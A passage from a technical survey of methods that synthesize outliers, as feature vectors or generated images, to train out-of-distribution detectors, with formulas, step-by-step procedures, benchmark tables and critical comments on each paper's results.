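Every class gets the same number of outliers, however few images it has. Peng and colleagues tried several intervals for $\xi$ and got the best results between two and three standard deviations on both datasets, which supports choosing outliers at an intermediate distance.

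### Choosing a direction

The outliers in VMF-GOS surround each class evenly. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, concentrate on the space between classes. Their method, HamOS, also places features on a sphere, and measures how far a point $z$ is from two classes by

$$P(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert z - z_{u(k)} \rVert + \lVert z - z_{v(k)} \rVert\big) ,$$

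where $z_{u(k)}$ and $z_{v(k)}$ are its $k$-th nearest neighbours in classes $u$ and $v$. For CIFAR, $k$ is 200. HamOS then samples as follows:

1. For each class, find the four nearest other classes and start a chain at the midpoint between each pair of class means, scaled to length 1.
2. Give the point a random velocity and move it over the sphere in three short steps. The gradient of $\log P$ bends its path towards higher values of $P$.
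3. Accept or reject the new position by the rule of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that can take long moves with few rejections.
4. Also reject the position if one class dominates there much more than at the midpoint. The largest class share of the estimated density may rise by at most about 10%.
5. Continue from the current position for five rounds and use the positions from all the rounds as outliers.

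With ten classes, this gives 200 outliers per batch. A chain tends to move outwards from its midpoint, so it produces outliers at several distances. The check in step 4 uses each class's share of the density, not the density itself. It therefore keeps outliers where no class dominates, but ID features may still be common there.

Karzanov and Detyniecki argue that outliers should also cover the sides of a class that face away from other classes. An ordinary classifier will confidently assign an OOD input to a class if the input lies on the far side of that class from its boundary with a neighbour. Their method, GCOS, therefore tries to enclose each class by moving away from the class mean in directions where the class varies little. In a two-dimensional map of the features, the GCOS outliers for two neighbouring classes gathered on the sides facing away from each other, while VOS outliers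 surrounded each class and also fell between them.

When a system has two sensors, an outlier can combine readings that do not belong together. *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this with Feature Mixing, a method that picks $N$ entries at random from each of the camera and lidar features of one scene and swaps them. If the camera features are (2, 5, 1) and the lidar features are (7, 0, 3), swapping the first camera entry with the last lidar entry gives (3, 5, 1) and (7, 0, 2).

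Liu and colleagues prove that the outlier $v$ stays within a fixed distance of the original vector $h$:

$$\lVert v - h \rVert \le \sqrt{2N}\,\delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference between any camera entry and any lidar entry. They describe this bound as small because $N$ is much smaller than the number of features, but the bound does not depend on the number of features. In their video experiments $N$ is 512, so the bound is $32\delta$. They also argue that the outliers have low likelihood, assuming Gaussian features and different averages for the two sensors. That argument concerns the average outlier, and a swap of two nearly equal entries changes almost nothing.

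### GCOS step by step

GCOS sets the distance with a calibration set of held-out ID images. It scores a feature vector by its squared Mahalanobis distance from a class,

$$S(z) = \sum_i \frac{\big((z-\mu)^\top v_i\big)^2}{\lambda_i + \epsilon} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the class mean, $v_i$ are the principal directions (the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix), $\lambda_i$ are the variances along them, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After a warm-up period, GCOS carries out steps 1 and 2 at the start of each pass through the training data, and the other steps for every batch:

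1. Compute the feature vectors of the calibration images, and from them each class's mean, principal directions and variances.
2. Score the calibration vectors of each class and record the 95th and 99th percentiles, $q_{95}$ and $q_{99}$.
3. Compute each class's mean and principal directions again from a queue of recent training features. Set aside the leading directions that together account for 90% of the variance, and keep the rest as low-variance directions.
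4. Choose a low-variance direction $v$, or the average of several, and consider the points $z(\alpha) = \mu + \alpha v$.
5. Find the distance $\alpha_{\text{inner}}$ at which $S(z(\alpha))$ reaches $q_{95}$. Start with the range from 0 to a set maximum and compute the score in the middle. If it is below $q_{95}$, keep the upper half of the range, and otherwise keep the lower half. Fifteen halvings reduce the range to 1/32,768 of its original length.
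6. Find $\alpha_{\text{outer}}$ in the same way, using $q_{99}$.
7. Draw $\alpha$ uniformly between $\alpha_{\text{inner}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{outer}}$, choose its sign at random, and use $\mu \pm \alpha v$ as a virtual outlier.
8. Compute the energies of the outliers and of the real training objects, and add the margin loss below to the classification loss.

For a class with 128 Gaussian features, $q_{95}$ is about 155 and $q_{99}$ about 168. If the class's standard deviation along $v$ is 0.05, and the calibration and training statistics agree, the GCOS outliers lie between 0.62 and 0.65 from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distance is 12.5 to 13.0, slightly less than the 14.0 of a VOS outlier with as many features. The VOS outlier's distance is spread over all 128 directions, and the roughly 1.2 standard deviations in each would be normal for a real feature vector. The GCOS outlier is more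 than 12 standard deviations from the mean in a single direction, where a real feature vector would hardly ever pass 4.

The margin loss compares the energy of a real object with that of an outlier:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ E(z_{\text{ID}}) - E(z_{\text{OOD}}) + m\big)\big] .$$

The margin $m$ is the difference between the 95th percentile and the median of the ID energies in the batch. If the median is −10 and the 95th percentile is −7, then $m = 3$. When paired with an ID object of median energy, an outlier with energy −8 adds a loss of 1, and one with energy −7 or higher adds nothing, so the outlier only has to reach the 95th percentile of the ID energies. Karzanov and Detyniecki's printed formula for the score in this loss omits the energy's minus sign. Taken literally, it would train the network to give outliers large logits.

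The percentiles come from conformal prediction, a way of setting thresholds with guaranteed error rates. The guarantee does not apply here, because the calibration images influence the training of the network that scores them. The computation needed to generate outliers grows in proportion to the number of classes, taking 0.04 seconds per batch with ten classes and 3.8 seconds with 1,000.

### Comparisons with VOS

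*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* reports that NPOS had an FPR95 13.40 percentage points lower than VOS. Li and Zhang compared both with HamOS by fine-tuning the same pretrained networks. They also included CIDER, which trains features to form tight, well-separated classes but uses no outliers. These are averages over far-OOD datasets, five for CIFAR and four for ImageNet:

| ID data and measure | VOS | CIDER | NPOS | HamOS |
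|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 0.914 | 0.958 | 0.966 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10, FPR95 | 42.4% | 16.3% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.810 | 0.836 |
| CIFAR-100, FPR95 | 58.6% | 49.6% | 51.4% | 46.7% |
| ImageNet, AUROC | 0.879 | 0.849 | 0.835 | 0.886 |
| ImageNet, FPR95 | 46.0% | 46.3% | 50.4% | 44.6% |

HamOS did much better than VOS on CIFAR-10, although the FPR95 of VOS there had a standard deviation of 21 points across runs. The two were close on ImageNet, where NPOS did worse than VOS and also lowered accuracy on known classes to 69.9%, compared with 76.3% for VOS and 76.1% for HamOS. On near-OOD data, HamOS beat every other method with CIFAR-10 as ID data, but no method was consistently best with CIFAR-100.

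Karzanov and Detyniecki concentrated on near-OOD data. They used four tasks: coloured digits with the colours reassigned, dog breeds missing from the training set, damaged versions of industrial objects (MVTec), and retinal photographs showing diseases other than the one the classifier grades. The digits keep their classes and change only in appearance, so that task tests covariate shift. These are the AUROCs, with a separate column for the average of five further GCOS runs:

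| Task | No outliers | VOS | NCIS | GCOS | GCOS, five-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.967 | 0.995 | 0.929 |
| Dog breeds | 0.884 | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.974 |
| Damaged objects | 0.949 | 0.804 | 0.965 | 0.956 | 0.987 |
| Retinal diseases | 0.697 | 0.705 | 0.753 | 0.792 | 0.766 |

GCOS has no clear advantage over VOS on digits and dogs, where its five-run means are lower than the VOS results, but it has one on the other two tasks. On damaged objects, detection was much worse after training with VOS than after training without outliers.

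GCOS also had a lower AUROC than VOS on the usual near-OOD pairs, at 0.825 vs. 0.871 with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution and CIFAR-100 as OOD, and 0.725 vs. 0.765 with the datasets swapped. With a 100-class subset of ImageNet as in-distribution, the average AUROCs over four far-OOD datasets were nearly equal, at 0.943 for GCOS and 0.941 for VOS. For object detection on PASCAL-VOC, GCOS had a slightly lower AUROC than VOS against COCO (0.877 vs. 0.887) and a slightly higher one against OpenImages (0.866 vs. 0.852). Its FPR95 was higher on both.

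Liu and colleagues compared Feature Mixing with other outlier rules on video clips of human actions, using the images and the motion between frames as the two kinds of input. With one collection of clips as ID data and four others as far-OOD data, Feature Mixing averaged an FPR95 of 20.0% and an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 29.4% and 0.933 for VOS. They left VOS out of the tests on camera and lidar data, where the system labels each lidar point, because VOS took 61 seconds to generate outliers that Feature Mixing produced in 0.013 seconds. On SemanticKITTI, a collection of real street scenes, vehicles counted as OOD, and Feature Mixing raised the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.915. The vehicles had been visible but unlabeled in the training scenes, so Liu and colleagues also built a simulated test with 34 kinds of unfamiliar object, on which the AUROC rose from 0.572 to 0.930.

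Peng and colleagues did not compare VMF-GOS with VOS. With the imbalanced CIFAR-100 as ID data, VMF-GOS averaged an AUROC of 0.771 over six OOD datasets, compared with 0.704 for DARL, which makes outliers by blending training images, and 0.729 for outlier exposure with real images. Much of the advantage over outlier exposure came from SVHN (0.984 vs. 0.776). VMF-GOS also did better on LSUN scenes (0.895 vs. 0.771) and slightly better on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD dataset (0.637 vs. 0.622), but worse on textures (0.711 vs. 0.767) and Places365 scenes (0.679 vs. 0.758).

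### Placement or loss

Most of these methods change the loss or the OOD score as well as the outliers, so a better result than VOS does not show that the outliers are better placed. HamOS, for example, scores inputs by nearest-neighbour distance instead of energy. On the CIFAR-10 classifier before any fine-tuning, this change of score alone reduced the FPR95 from 41.9% to 22.9%. Training with CIDER's loss, which HamOS also uses, reduced it to 16.3%, and HamOS reached 10.5%, so the outliers account for roughly the last six points.

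The outliers had some effect on the features. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the average angle between an OOD test image and the nearest class mean was 59° for CIDER and 79° for HamOS. The average angle between ID images and their own class mean was about 35° for both, so HamOS moved OOD inputs further from the class means without making the classes tighter. However, the loss that Li and Zhang print for the outliers has the opposite sign to the outlier exposure loss. Minimising it as written would make an outlier's class probabilities as uneven as possible, which contradicts their stated aim that the outliers should not belong to any class.

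Karzanov and Detyniecki tested placement more directly by training with GCOS outliers and the VOS loss. In the table, the far-OOD rows are averages over LSUN, Places and Textures:

| ID data and OOD data | VOS outliers, VOS loss | GCOS outliers, VOS loss | GCOS outliers, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near (CIFAR-100) | 0.871 | 0.836 | 0.825 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.920 | 0.898 | 0.935 |
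| CIFAR-100, near (CIFAR-10) | 0.765 | 0.761 | 0.725 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.805 |

On CIFAR, moving the outliers either lowered the AUROC or hardly changed it, and the margin loss helped in only one row. But on the retinal photographs, the whole gain came from moving the outliers. GCOS outliers with the VOS loss scored 0.801, compared with 0.705 for VOS and 0.792 for the full method. In further tests, averaging more low-variance directions improved detection, while the number of outliers per class had no clear effect.

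The video experiments of Liu and colleagues also kept the training procedure and the energy score fixed while changing the outliers. The average FPR95 was 29.7% without outliers, 29.4% with VOS, 24.9% with NPOS, 24.7% with simple blends of training features and 20.0% with Feature Mixing. On one of the four OOD collections, which shows people working in kitchens, both VOS and Feature Mixing had a higher FPR95 than training without outliers. Placement clearly mattered in these experiments, but its effects don't carry over to every task. Blends of known objects made OOD detection much worse in the object-detection tests of Du and colleagues.

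In VMF-GOS, most of the gain came from a contrastive loss that includes the outliers, so its ablation cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the outliers. Adding VOS's energy loss raised the AUROC by only 0.007 on imbalanced CIFAR-10 and 0.012 on imbalanced CIFAR-100. The gain also depended on the score used at test time. On imbalanced CIFAR-100, the full method had an AUROC of 0.703 with the plain energy score, slightly below the 0.715 of ordinary training. It reached 0.771 only with ODIN, which slightly alters each image to increase the classifier's confidence before computing the score.

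## Generating outlier images and text

An outlier generated as an image passes through the whole classifier during training, instead of only the end as a feature vector does. A person can also look at the image, unlike a feature vector, and check whether it shows something unfamiliar. The generator must be able to produce convincing images of things outside the training data.

### A generator trained against the classifier

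Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator $G$ turns random noise into images, and its discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. They trained both jointly with a classifier, whose parameters are $\theta$:

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, p(x'))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\log(1-D(x'))\big] .$$

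Here $p(x')$ is the classifier's class probabilities for a generated image $x'$, and $U$ gives every class the same probability. The second term equals the outlier exposure penalty up to a constant. The classifier reduces it by becoming less certain about generated images, and the generator reduces it by producing images the classifier is already uncertain about. The last two terms pull the generated images towards the real data. Together these effects should place the outliers at the edge of the data, and *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) describes $\beta$ as controlling how close to the edge they lie.

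Lee and colleagues used two classes of points on a plane to show why outliers should be close to the training data. With 100 outliers scattered over a square with sides of 100 units, the classifier stayed overconfident near the training data. It was confident only around the training data when the 100 outliers were scattered over a square with sides of 40. The outliers in the smaller square were also denser, at one per 16 square units rather than one per 100.

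In a similar demonstration, the GAN's samples surrounded two clusters of data instead of filling them, but the classifier had already learned from random points to be uncertain outside the clusters. An ordinary classifier can be very confident on the side of a class that faces away from the other classes. Early in joint training, the second term may therefore steer the generator to the space between classes and leave the outer edge uncovered.

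Joint training is also hard to keep stable. Each round updates the discriminator, the generator and the classifier in turn, and every update changes the goal of the other networks. The discriminator's update increases the joint objective, contrary to Lee and colleagues' claim that the procedure steadily decreases it and so must converge. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) lists training instability and mode collapse, where a generator produces only a few kinds of image, as GAN problems that diffusion models avoid.

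With LSUN scenes as OOD data, the GAN reduced the FPR95 from 86.0% to 60.9% when CIFAR-10 was the ID data, and from 53.7% to 1.1% when SVHN was. Lee and colleagues also trained with real images as outliers. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, SVHN house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.348 against LSUN, which is worse than chance, compared with 0.751 for the GAN. For the SVHN classifier, CIFAR-10 photographs worked slightly better than the GAN, with an FPR95 of 0.0%. These results are somewhat biased in the method's favour, because Lee and colleagues tuned the settings on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and reported the best test result.

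### From a class name to an unlikely image

Text-to-image diffusion models removed the need to train a generator. Stable Diffusion, an open model, learned from 5 billion captioned images. Its text encoder turns a prompt into vectors called embeddings, which guide the denoiser at every step. The remaining difficulty is the prompt, since it is hard to find words for something that lies just outside a dataset. The method in *Dream the Impossible*, Dream-OOD, therefore alters the embedding instead of the words:

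1. Take the text encoder's embedding $T(y)$ of each ID class name $y$.
2. Train an image encoder so that each ID image's feature vector $z$, scaled to length 1, matches the embedding of its class name better than those of the other classes. With a temperature $t$ of 0.1, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{T(y)^\top z/t}}{\sum_j e^{T(y_j)^\top z/t}} .$$

3. Apply the sampling rule of NPOS, adding Gaussian noise to isolated feature vectors and keeping the most isolated result.
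4. Rescale the result to the length of the original class-name embedding and put it in that embedding's place in a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a [class]".
5. Let Stable Diffusion draw the image. Repeat this to get 1,000 images per class, then train a classifier on them with the VOS loss.

Step 2 makes the method possible by putting images and class names in the same space, so Stable Diffusion can decode an image feature as if it were a word. Adding more noise in step 3 produces stranger images. As the noise increased, images based on jellyfish and ladybirds became less and less related to those classes, and with too much noise they became too easy for the classifier to learn much from them.

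Du and colleagues compared Dream-OOD with simpler ways to choose the embedding, using 100 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-100) as ID data. Dream-OOD had an AUROC of 0.920. Adding noise directly to the class-name embeddings gave 0.899, and averaging the embeddings of two classes gave 0.908. Using the names of the other 900 ImageNet classes gave 0.878, less than the 0.895 from the energy score without outliers. Objects from other classes were therefore less useful than distorted versions of the known ones, at least for detecting the plants, scenes and textures in this test.

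### Just across the decision boundary

An isolated feature vector need not lie near the boundary between two classes. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, argue that outliers near this boundary are more informative. Their method keeps Dream-OOD's text-aligned encoder and its decoder but changes how it makes the embedding:

1. Move each ID feature vector in small steps that make the classifier less certain of the correct class $y$:

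$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z), y)\big) ,$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss, $f$ is the classifier and $\alpha$ is 0.015.

2. Count the steps until the predicted class changes, up to a maximum of 100. This count serves as the distance to the boundary.
3. Keep the 5% of feature vectors with the lowest counts.
4. Move these across the boundary and then two steps further.
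5. Decode the results with Stable Diffusion and train on the images as Dream-OOD does.

A step that changes each of the 768 entries in Stable Diffusion's text embedding by 0.015 moves the vector by about 0.42, which is large relative to its starting length of 1. Crossing the boundary also leads towards another known class rather than out of the data altogether. Liao and colleagues tried zero to five extra steps and found that two worked best. They warn that more steps can move a feature vector into an in-distribution region.

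With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the full method, which moves the feature vectors closest to the boundary across it, reached an FPR95 of 10.7%. Moving randomly chosen vectors instead gave 44.3%. The whole process took about 16.7 hours, nearly all of it spent generating the images and training the classifier. Dream-OOD took about as long.

### Steering the sampler

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, object that a small change to an embedding can change the image completely or hardly at all. It also changes mainly what the image depicts, so it rarely produces unfamiliar styles. GOOD starts from an ordinary prompt naming an ID class and intervenes while the diffusion model is drawing. At each step, the model's current estimate of the clean image, $\hat x$, goes through an ordinary classifier trained on the ID data, which gives an OOD score $S(\hat x)$. The method then moves the image in directions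 that increase this score:

$$x_{t-1} = \text{ordinary step} + a_t \nabla_{x_t} S(\hat x) + b_t \nabla_{\hat x} S(\hat x) .$$

The weights $a_t$ and $b_t$ set the strength of the two corrections, one computed through the denoiser and one directly on the clean estimate. $S$ is the energy for some images and the distance to the nearest training features for others. Images range from almost normal to obviously strange as steering gets stronger, so Gao and colleagues mixed many strengths, using 25 combinations for the energy and seven settings for the feature distance.

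GOOD produced 23,000 images, compared with 100,000 for Dream-OOD. Each GOOD image takes 5.7 times as long to generate as an unsteered one, so the full set takes about as long as 131,000 unsteered images. GOOD saves time elsewhere because it needs no text-aligned encoder.

These are the averages over four OOD datasets for ImageNet-100 and five for CIFAR-100, none of them near-OOD. "Energy" is a classifier trained without outliers:

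| Method | ImageNet-100: FPR95 | ImageNet-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 48.7% | 0.895 | 80.2% | 0.771 |
| GAN | 85.4% | 0.670 | 87.4% | 0.692 |
| VOS | 49.0% | 0.900 | 74.0% | 0.795 |
| NPOS | 44.0% | 0.890 | 46.7% | 0.859 |
| Dream-OOD | 38.8% | 0.920 | 40.3% | 0.902 |
| BOOD | 35.4% | 0.924 | 10.7% | 0.974 |
| GOOD, energy score | 30.8% | 0.928 | – | – |
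| GOOD, combined score | 17.7% | 0.963 | 19.5% | 0.947 |

The diffusion-based methods all beat VOS. Using the GAN's outliers did worse than using none and reduced accuracy on ImageNet-100's known classes from 87.6% to 79.5%.

Most of GOOD's lead on ImageNet-100 comes from its test-time score, which adds the energy to the feature distance. GOOD weights the two by comparing the feature distances of the whole test set with those of held-out ID data, which a detector that receives one input at a time could not do. With the energy alone, its FPR95 is still lower than the 33.9% of NCIS, which draws its outliers with a volume-preserving network, but GOOD's AUROC is slightly below NCIS's 0.933.

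On CIFAR-100, GOOD started from a better classifier, which had an FPR95 of 48.3% without any outliers, compared with 80.2% for the one in the other tests. Gao and colleagues also left BOOD, which has the lower FPR95, out of their CIFAR-100 comparison. The main comparisons for Dream-OOD, BOOD and GOOD do not include a classifier trained on real outliers, so they cannot show whether generated images can adequately replace real ones.

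### Editing familiar photographs

One can also start from a real ID photograph and replace its subject. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this in a method called SynOOD:

1. LLaVA, a language model that can also process images, lists what else is in the photograph. For a panda, this might be bamboo, a tourist, a leaf and a railing.
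2. An inpainting diffusion model adds noise to the photograph and redraws it from a prompt made of these background items. The mask covers the whole image, so anything can change.
3. An ImageNet classifier computes the energy of the result. The gradient of a loss based on this energy adjusts the noise, and the model redraws the image. This happens three times.

In the resulting images, an hourglass became sky, clouds and vines against a similar background, and lipsticks became flowers. Step 3 is meant to move the image towards the OOD side of the boundary, but the loss as printed would lower the energy and so move the image away from that side.

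SynOOD uses its edited images to improve NegLabel, a detector built on CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space. NegLabel compares an image with the ID class names and about 11,000 other words, and flags it as OOD if the other words fit better. SynOOD matches each edited image to one of these words, then trains a small extra layer and adjusts about half of the word vectors.

With all of ImageNet as ID data, the average AUROC over four far-OOD datasets rose from 0.942 for NegLabel to 0.970, and the FPR95 fell from 25.4% to 14.3%. VOS had an AUROC of 0.912 and an FPR95 of 41.3%, but it did not use CLIP, so the comparison does little to isolate the effect of the outliers. A better test kept the training the same but generated the images directly from NegLabel's other words. The FPR95 was then 21.9%, so much of the gain came from editing real photographs.

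The gain was uneven. On two scene datasets, the FPR95 fell from 35.6% to 12.1% for Places but stayed at about 20.5% for SUN. On near-OOD data, the AUROC rose only from 0.755 to 0.776, while several methods trained on ImageNet's full labelled training set reached roughly 0.80.

### Outliers that a language model proposes

VOS misses most unfamiliar objects on roads because the object detector never draws a box around them. Ilyas and colleagues address this by painting unusual objects into street scenes and training the detector to find them. They asked ChatGPT for "a list of objects that are unusual for a street scene" and got 90 kinds, including animals and household items. Stable Diffusion then painted these over known objects or onto empty stretches of road.

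Grounding DINO, a detector that finds whatever a text prompt names, checked each painted region. If it found the new object, it supplied a tight box. If it found the original kind of object, Ilyas and colleagues restored the original image content, and if it found nothing, they discarded the box. They ended up with 15,604 painted outliers in 10,702 images and trained the detector to recognise them as one additional class:

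| Test set | Found by VOS | Found after training on painted objects | False detections, VOS | False detections, painted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 2.9% | 85.2% | 17 | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 39.8% | 57.3% | 2,359 | 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 17.3% | 64.6% | 921 | 2,565 |

The improvement came with slightly lower accuracy on known objects, with a mean average precision of 40.6 compared with 42.0 for VOS. Using a quarter of the painted objects gave most of the benefit. Grounding DINO could also find unfamiliar objects without outlier training, with an average precision of 48.3 on RoadObstacle. Training it on painted objects raised this to 54.3.

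A language model can write the outliers for text classifiers. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) did this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Synthetic Data Generation* for tasks such as recognising toxic comments.

### Generated images that show known classes

A generator meant to produce outliers can still produce images that resemble the training data. Lee and colleagues' GAN, which was meant to avoid MNIST's digits, still generated some digit-like images, and Du and colleagues found that averaging two class embeddings easily produces images of in-distribution classes.

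In one test, Liao and colleagues decoded boundary features without first moving them across the boundary, so the "outliers" mostly showed known classes. The FPR95 rose to 99.6% and the AUROC fell to 0.078, meaning the detector usually rated an ordinary CIFAR-100 image as stranger than an OOD image. Accuracy on known classes was still 76.5%, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure.

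Dream-OOD and BOOD try to prevent this by choosing embeddings that are isolated or beyond the boundary, but neither checks the finished images. The street-scene study used Grounding DINO to check its images and found 1,307 cases where Stable Diffusion had painted over a car with another car. Restoring the originals raised the average precision for cars from 51.0 to 54.7.

Some generated images are not clearly ID or OOD. GOOD's altered hens have distorted combs, feathers and claws but still look broadly like hens. Many of them would count as ID under the usual convention, in which a blurry dog is still a dog. Training a classifier to reject them might make it reject unusual but genuine hens, and measuring accuracy on ordinary test images would not reveal this.

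### Artefacts of generation

A classifier might also learn to recognise traces of the generator instead of unfamiliar content. These detectors improved on real OOD photographs, which carry no such traces, so they did not rely on the traces alone. Traces of resizing are a more serious concern, because test images can share them. Stable Diffusion usually generates images at 512 by 512 pixels, which must be shrunk to 32 by 32 for CIFAR-100. *OpenOOD v1.5* left out resized LSUN because of such resizing traces.

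GOOD's results on CIFAR-100 fit this concern. Resized LSUN, iSUN and Places365 all consist largely of scenes, yet training on the generated images had very different effects on their FPR95:

| OOD data | No outliers | GOOD, 512-pixel generator | GOOD, 128-pixel generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resized LSUN | 42.8% | 18.8% | 6.1% |
| iSUN | 31.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Places365 | 65.2% | 65.9% | 54.9% |

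Gao and colleagues attribute the smaller generator's advantage partly to losing less information in resizing. In BOOD's failed test, however, image content must have influenced the detector more than traces of the generation process did. The decoded images of known classes in that test came from the same generator and should have carried the same traces. If the detector had relied on those traces, it would still have flagged LSUN and iSUN, and the average AUROC could not have fallen to 0.078.

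Du and colleagues also used their method to generate images of known classes, and adding these to the training data improved the classifier's accuracy from 87.3% to 88.5%. These images could also be used to test directly whether a detector has learned the generator's traces, because such a detector would flag them as OOD.

### What the generator has already seen

Dream-OOD needs only ID images and class names from its user, but Stable Diffusion's 5 billion training images almost certainly include scenes, plants and textures like those in the tests, so the method resembles outlier exposure with a very large outside collection. Images of 900 other ImageNet classes did worst as outliers, which suggests that coverage alone doesn't explain Dream-OOD's success. This evidence is weak because the OOD test images were chosen to avoid those classes too.

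The generator's training data also limit which outliers it can produce. With ImageNet-100 as ID data and textures as OOD data, Dream-OOD had an FPR95 of 54.0% and BOOD had 51.9%, while NPOS, which synthesizes outliers only in feature space, had 9.0%. Gao and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion can't easily generate images with features similar to those of the textures. Liao and colleagues likewise expect BOOD to perform worse on data that look very different from what the diffusion model learned.

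Ilyas and colleagues tested the effect of one form of overlap. Of ChatGPT's 90 kinds of object, 20 also appear in the test sets. Removing those 20 lowered the average precision of the DINO-DETR detector by at most 1.5 points, and removing 20 kinds that do not appear in the test sets lowered it by less than one point. For Grounding DINO on LostAndFound, the drops were 3.6 and 4.1 points respectively. The loss therefore seems to come mostly from having less variety rather than from losing the specific test objects.

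This test covers only the painted objects. DINO-DETR had already been trained on COCO, which has a labelled sheep category, and RoadAnomaly contains pictures of flocks of sheep on roads. Sheep therefore count as unfamiliar only because they are missing from the detector's current list of classes.

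## How the three families compare, and what the benchmarks measure

The three families differ in what a user has to supply before a detector can run, and in how long the detector then takes on each input:

| Family | Class labels | Retrains the classifier | Generative model of the ID data | Outside data | Work at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | No | No | Yes | Only in some repairs | One pass for a flow such as Glow, many for a diffusion model |
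| Reconstruction and other uses of a denoiser | No | No | Yes, except in DiffPath | A pretrained network, if the distance is perceptual | 10 to 10,000 network calls |
| Outliers as feature vectors | Yes | Yes | At most a simple one, of the features | No | One pass through the classifier |
| Outliers as images | Yes | Yes | Not with a ready-made generator | The generator's training data | One pass through the classifier |

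Lu and colleagues' survey classifies synthetic-outlier methods as training with in-distribution (ID) data only. This describes VOS well, since it fits its Gaussians to the classifier's own features. It describes SHIFT less well, since SHIFT uses a pretrained diffusion model to replace the known objects in ID photographs. Synthetic-outlier methods do most of their computation during training. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* reports training times on ImageNet-100 of 30.8 minutes for NPOS and 30.0 minutes for VOS.

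### Thirteen detectors on 12 dataset pairs

Javid and colleagues compared 13 detectors that use a generative model and no class labels. One was their own method, DUO, which combines reconstruction error with the sensitivity of a layer inside the denoiser. CelebA, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN each served as ID data against the other three, with every image at 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives AUROCs for nine of the detectors on three difficult pairs, the average over all 12 pairs, and the time per image where they measured it:

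| Detector | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, CelebA | Average of 12 pairs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.558 | 0.480 | 0.484 | 0.584 | – |
| Typicality | 0.558 | 0.538 | 0.464 | 0.701 | – |
| SCOPED | 0.553 | 0.446 | 0.821 | 0.756 | – |
| LMD | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.595 | 0.771 | 190.85 |
| GEPC | 0.582 | 0.427 | 0.563 | 0.784 | 0.15 |
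| DiffPath | 0.554 | 0.475 | 0.887 | 0.784 | 0.29 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.496 | 0.817 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.427 | 0.838 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.544 | 0.897 | 0.28 |

Half of the 12 pairs, those with CelebA or SVHN as ID data, are nearly solved, with DUO averaging 0.998 and EigenScore 0.961. On the other half, which use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID data, DUO averaged 0.796 and EigenScore 0.716.

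On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, eight of the 13 detectors did worse than chance. DUO's lead over EigenScore there is too small to mean much, because with the test's 500 ID and 500 OOD images, an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.017. DiffPath's 0.887 on CIFAR-100 against CelebA came from a diffusion model trained on CelebA, so the network had already learned the faces that count as OOD. On SVHN against CelebA, the same model gave DiffPath an AUROC of only 0.328.

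Javid and colleagues proposed the winning method, so this was not an independent test, although they followed the protocol that Shoushtari and colleagues used for EigenScore. Neither method's settings were chosen using OOD images in this test. When OOD images were used to help choose settings, EigenScore averaged 0.869 and DUO 0.920, a similar gap.

The running times are for one image at a time on an NVIDIA A100 graphics card. At these speeds, a test set of 10,000 images would take LMD 22 days, DUO 47 minutes and GEPC 25 minutes. DUO calls the network 197 times and DiffPath only ten, but the two take about the same time because DUO can make many of its calls in parallel.

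The detectors ranked differently in further tests. With ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels as ID data, DDPM-OOD scored 0.208 against SVHN, down from 0.944 with CIFAR-10 as ID data. LMD scored 0.901 against SVHN but 0.486 against textures. DUO was more consistent, scoring 0.952 against SVHN and 0.813 against textures. With either CIFAR dataset as ID data, EigenScore beat DUO on two collections of scenes, LSUN and iSUN, but DUO was far better on textures.

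### Outlier synthesis against plain classifier scores

VOS and its successors are missing from that comparison because they need class labels and a classifier to train. OpenOOD v1.5 does cover them, with the same network, ResNet-18, for every method on the smaller datasets. Zhang and colleagues tuned the scores that need no retraining on a few OOD images from classes that do not appear in the test. These are average AUROCs, where CIDER trains for compact classes without outliers and outlier exposure uses real images:

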